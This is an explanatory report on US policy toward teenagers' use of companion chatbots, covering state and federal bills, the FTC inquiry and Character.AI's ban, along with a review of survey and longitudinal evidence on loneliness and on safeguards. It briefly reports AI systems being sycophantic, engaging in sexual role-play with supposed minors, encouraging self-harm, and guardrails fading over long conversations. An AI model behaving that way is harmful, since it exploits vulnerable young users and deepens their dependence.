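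On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had introduced that February. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions could lead to a total ban on minors' use. Like the advisory, the bill addressed dangerous content, but it would have gone further than the panel advised.

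Lawmakers tried again in 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Padilla's SB 1119 passed the state Senate 39–0 and was before an Assembly committee on 1 July. A companion bill, AB 2023, would require annual independent audits and allow harmed children to sue. The audits would bring California closer to the outside testing that Prinstein wanted, but they would also revive a proposal Padilla made before the advisory was published.

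### Washington and Character.AI

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children and teenagers. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry has more in common with the APA's letter nine months earlier, which asked the agency to investigate, than with the advisory. But Evans had complained mainly about chatbots with false credentials. Consumer groups had also complained, and the lawsuits were national news.

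Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, a federal bill, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional, and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House.

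Of the measures that only resemble the advisory, this bill has the most plausible connection to it. Hawley chaired the hearing at which Prinstein testified, and the bill's disclosure rules correspond to two of Prinstein's requests. But Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's parents had also told senators about their sons, as eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* reports, and Hawley credited families like theirs. At the committee vote, he shared their accounts and said, "This has got to stop," according to The Fulcrum. The bill's ban on companions also goes well beyond what the APA had requested.

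Character.AI announced its own ban in late October 2025, saying that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. The advisory had asked for safer versions of such products, so the ban was closer to Common Sense Media's position than to the APA's. By then the company faced the FTC's questions and several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, which are more likely causes of the ban than the nonbinding advisory.

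### Age checks, privacy and speech

The GUARD Act would identify minors through strict age verification, so adults would have to prove their age too. Estimating age from behavior spares most people that step, but Vaishnavi J warns that it "edges closer to surveillance" because it requires analyzing what users do. Collecting less data protects privacy but makes mistakes more likely. She says companies can reduce this conflict with methods such as estimating age on the user's own device or using cryptographic proofs that confirm age without revealing identity. Those methods sacrifice some accuracy and ease of use, but they weaken the claim that protecting children must reduce everyone's privacy.

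Civil liberties and privacy groups have also criticized the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. A ban raises harder free speech questions than a reminder does because it also blocks teenagers from harmless or useful conversations. Supporters can answer that these laws regulate a product's design. Judge Conway distinguished design from ideas when she allowed claims about the app's missing age checks but not about the ideas in it. Her ruling left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, so it gives neither side a firm precedent.

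OpenAI has argued against keeping teenagers off AI because they deserve access to safe systems. The APA similarly hopes that teenagers can have safe systems, and it avoids the worst legal objections by asking for better products instead of a ban. But the argument depends on safe systems being available, and the tests of ChatGPT for Teens suggest that the most popular chatbot was not yet safe.

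## What research shows about the advisory's claims

The panel assumed that many adolescents turn to chatbots for company or support, that they trust chatbots too readily, that such use can displace human relationships, and that better safeguards would reduce the harm. It had little direct evidence for any of these assumptions in June 2025. One of its members wrote in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* that "we are still learning." Researchers have since shown that using chatbots for company or support is common and tends to go with distress. They know much less about whether it causes the distress, or whether any safeguard prevents it.

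### How many adolescents turn to chatbots for support

Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, published a month after the advisory, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Among those who had tried one, 19% spent at least as much time with companions as with their real friends, according to Scientific American. That is about 14% of all teenagers.

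Later surveys gave figures from 12% to nearly two-thirds, mainly because they asked about different things. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey about mental health advice. The Pew Research Center asked about advice or emotional support. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports Pew's result, and CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* describes its sample. Education Week (2026) covered a survey by Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covered one by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. The University of Ottawa (uOttawa) surveyed students in Ontario.

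| Survey | Who answered | What they had used chatbots for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, September–October 2025 | Advice or emotional support | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Mental health advice | 19.2% |
| uOttawa | 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12, May 2025–March 2026 | Emotional support or personal advice | About 20% |
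| Thorn | More than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, 2025 | Guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic | 29% |
| JED | 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 | Schoolwork, and also company or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

The JED category is very broad. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" The category would presumably include him, though few people would say he had a relationship with the chatbot.

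McBain and colleagues asked about a more serious use, seeking mental health advice from a chatbot. Their figure is up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to The Washington Times (2026). But only 42.8% of those who had sought such advice did so at least monthly, or about 8% of the age group.

Some widely reported numbers don't measure rates of use. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 42% of high school students said they *or someone they knew* had used AI for companionship, according to WBHM's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*. One student with an AI companion may have dozens of acquaintances who could all answer yes.

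Even Pew's figure is about one teenager in eight, so the panel was right that many adolescents use chatbots this way. Far fewer regularly rely on chatbots this way than have tried it.

### Whether they trust chatbots too readily

Prinstein argues that teenagers are vulnerable because they crave social reward before their self-control matures, a combination he called "all gas pedal and weak brakes". In his testimony, he supported the claim about craving with a study of how teenagers respond to "likes" on social media and a paper on their sensitivity to being judged. For self-control, he cited research on the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain that restrains impulses. The three works date from 2002 to 2016, and none is about chatbots.

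Applying these findings to chatbots assumes that praise from a program affects a teenager much as praise from another teenager does, which may not be true. A "like" is valuable because a classmate chose to give it, while a chatbot flatters everyone. On the other hand, a chatbot's praise is instant and never runs out. Even if the assumption is right, a craving for approval would better explain why teenagers keep coming back than why they believe what they read.

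Direct evidence on what people believe about chatbots was weak in 2025. Prinstein told senators that people of all ages think a chatbot's answers are more accurate than other information online. The two papers he cited concern adolescents' use of AI for schoolwork and German students' use of ChatGPT, but a student can find a tool useful for homework without thinking it especially accurate. Another Scientific American article describes a Stanford University study of students who used the companion app Replika. It found that 90% of them thought their companion was "humanlike", but these students had chosen to use such an app.

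In newer research by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice said it was somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told nobody they were doing it. That is worrying because bad advice can seem helpful, and adults can't correct advice they don't know about. But students are also growing more skeptical of AI. GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI* cites RAND surveys of students from middle school to college in which the share who said AI harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% during 2025, even as more of them used it for homework.

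An AI's agreement may harm users even when they know they are talking to an AI. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to be considerate toward others and more dependent on the AI. The finding supports Prinstein's concern about constant agreement, but the study did not focus on adolescents.

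The advisory claimed that adolescents question chatbots less than adults do. To test this, researchers would have to give both groups the same mixture of good and bad answers and compare how many errors each group notices. The surveys do not make that comparison. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, but that may only be because older people have more freedom and more worries.

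### Whether chatbots cause loneliness or lonely people seek chatbots

The fear that chatbots will displace friends comes from research on human friendship. Prinstein testified that teenagers who get on well with their peers have less anxiety, depression and substance abuse over the next forty years, and tend to earn more and live longer. That is a good reason to protect friendships, but it is not evidence that chatbots damage them.

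Prinstein told senators that AI companions may relieve adults' loneliness briefly but worsen it over time, and that adolescents who use AI for company are consistently lonelier and in worse mental health. He supported these claims with one footnote, which cites an unpublished manuscript by Anne Maheux and two colleagues at the University of North Carolina, where Prinstein is also a professor. Its title refers to "young adults". The APA's definition of adolescents includes people in their early twenties, but findings about them are a poor guide to 13-year-olds. Prinstein disclosed in another footnote that several of his sources were preprints or preliminary data, but he presented this finding more confidently than that caveat warrants.

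Later research has also linked using AI for emotional support to poorer mental health. In the JED survey, students who used AI when in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. A University of Ottawa study found that students who relied on chatbots for emotional support were more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others.

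But a cross-sectional study, which measures people once, cannot show what causes such a link. Suppose a survey finds that the loneliest students in a school talk to chatbots the most. The chatbots may have drawn them away from their friends, or they may have had no friends to begin with and wanted someone to talk to. They may also have recently changed schools, which left them lonely and with empty evenings. The survey results would look the same in each case, and adding another 30,000 students would not show which explanation was right. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, told NPR that her data cannot show which came first.

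Some young people may have few relationships for a chatbot to displace. GeekWire reports that one in eight children who use chatbots say they talk to one because they have no one else to talk to, and that the figure is nearly one in four among vulnerable children.

Longitudinal studies can at least show which change came first. The largest, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Its results depend on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use felt more isolated later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected used chatbots more later, but chatbot use had no significant effect on later connection.

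*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closest to testing displacement. It surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people, as the panel feared. However, the same pattern could appear if people whose social lives were already shrinking kept up their AI companionships for longer.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found both a benefit and a risk. Researchers surveyed the students, many of whom are probably within the APA's age range, three times. Those who felt supported by AI were less lonely at the next survey, but also more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted loneliness later. The researchers warned against reading this as cause and effect. They also tried a stricter analysis to separate changes within a person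 from lasting differences between people, but it produced no usable result.

Experiments address the problem more directly because researchers randomly assign who uses a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, at least for people who did not seek them out.

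Another randomized study, lasting several weeks, had mixed results. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reports that heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and reliance, while other patterns of use brought short-term relief. But if participants chose how much to use the chatbot, they were not randomly assigned to heavy or light use, and the loneliest participants may have used it most.

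Some studies have also found benefits. UMass Chan Medical School notes that Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy, reduced depressive symptoms in college students after two weeks. That result is weak evidence about romantic characters on Character.AI, because Woebot has a therapeutic purpose. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a more relevant study, a large one of Japanese adults, in which users of AI companions reported higher well-being and the link was strongest among lonely people. The study does not show that companions caused the higher well-being, but it makes the case against them look less settled than Prinstein suggested.

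Maheux now thinks the influence may run both ways. She told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people with worse mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. This fits the studies better than the idea that chatbots simply make happy teenagers lonely. However, much of the stronger evidence concerns adults, and her team's study of middle schoolers in one state had not been published as of October 2026.

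### What psychologists have seen in their patients

The APA surveyed licensed psychologists in April 2026, and 1,242 responded. The APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 36% had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot, and 15% had patients whose thinking was becoming distorted or delusional. More psychologists reported benefits. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% said patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

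These are percentages of psychologists, not patients. A psychologist with one dependent patient out of a hundred counts the same as one with twenty, so the 15% figure does not mean that chatbots cause delusions in 15% of users. The survey covered patients of all ages who were already in treatment. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed it, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to respond. The results can help identify problems to study, but they can't show how common those problems are among teenagers.

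### Whether safeguards reduce harm

When the advisory appeared, the main evidence on safeguards showed that Character.AI's often failed. In November 2025 Common Sense Media tested leading chatbots as sources of mental health support for teenagers and found that they had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm. It still rated the risk "unacceptable" because the chatbots could not safely deal with the full range of mental health conditions. According to Education Week (2025), representatives of two of the companies objected that the testers had overlooked features that protect users.

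A chatbot that passes a short test may still fail in a longer conversation. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told members of Congress that in conversations lasting days or weeks "those guardrails quickly go away", according to KATC. The panel worried most about people who talk to chatbots for that long.

Age limits have worked poorly. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but Common Sense Media's 2026 survey found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, according to NPR. Prinstein told senators that 10% to 20% of children under 13 used generative AI on their devices despite parental controls or monitoring apps, though this figure also came from an unpublished manuscript. Predicting users' ages from their behavior might work better, but OpenAI had not published error rates for its age prediction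 when it launched ChatGPT for Teens.

Sycophancy is hard to regulate because no single setting controls it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs and policy questions for Congress, explained in its November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* that companies have to adjust several parts of a system, including its standing instructions and the reward signals used in training, and that users may also have to change settings or prompts. A lonely 14-year-old is unlikely to ask a chatbot to be less agreeable, so in practice companies have to make these changes. GAO also reported that the Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, and that experts thought some existing guardrails might be ineffective.

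These tests and figures measure whether a safeguard operates, but none shows whether teenagers are better off with it. A chatbot might display every required reminder without changing how attached users become. Nicholas Epley and colleagues argued in 2007 that people who lack company are quicker to see a mind in something that responds to them, so reminders may have the least effect on the loneliest users. Researchers could measure the effect of reminders by randomly assigning teenagers to versions of a chatbot with and without them, then comparing the teenagers' friendships some months later.

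### Acting before the evidence is in

Lawmakers have not waited for such trials. State legislatures introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). In August the Congressional Research Service wrote that much of the evidence comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggested that Congress consider funding longitudinal research. Much of the public alarm comes from individual tragedies. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes "a handful of alarming stories" that drew attention despite otherwise positive coverage. Such cases show that things can go badly wrong, but not how often they do or which rule would have prevented it.

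The APA argues that waiting would repeat the mistake made with social media. The evidence for that comparison is weaker than Prinstein suggested to senators. He supported his claim about social media's harm with a 2014 review of online risks to children and a 2008 paper on online "predators", neither of which can show how today's platforms have affected teenagers' mental health.

His claim that the technology changes faster than researchers can study it is better supported. A five-year study begun in 2025 would report in 2030 on chatbots that nobody uses anymore. Lawmakers who wait for conclusive long-term results about current products will never act.

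But restrictions can also do harm. Four in ten teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services, according to figures The Washington Times cites from McBain and colleagues' paper. A chatbot may be the only source of advice some of them are willing to use. Teenagers who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to consult a chatbot, so chatbots are not simply replacing professional care.

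Requiring companies to publish their error rates and open their data to independent researchers makes sense whether chatbots turn out to be harmful, harmless or helpful. Banning companions for minors needs a stronger justification. Tests in which some products engaged in sexual role-play with supposed 14-year-olds justify banning those products for minors, but the loneliness studies do not yet justify a ban on chatbots in general.
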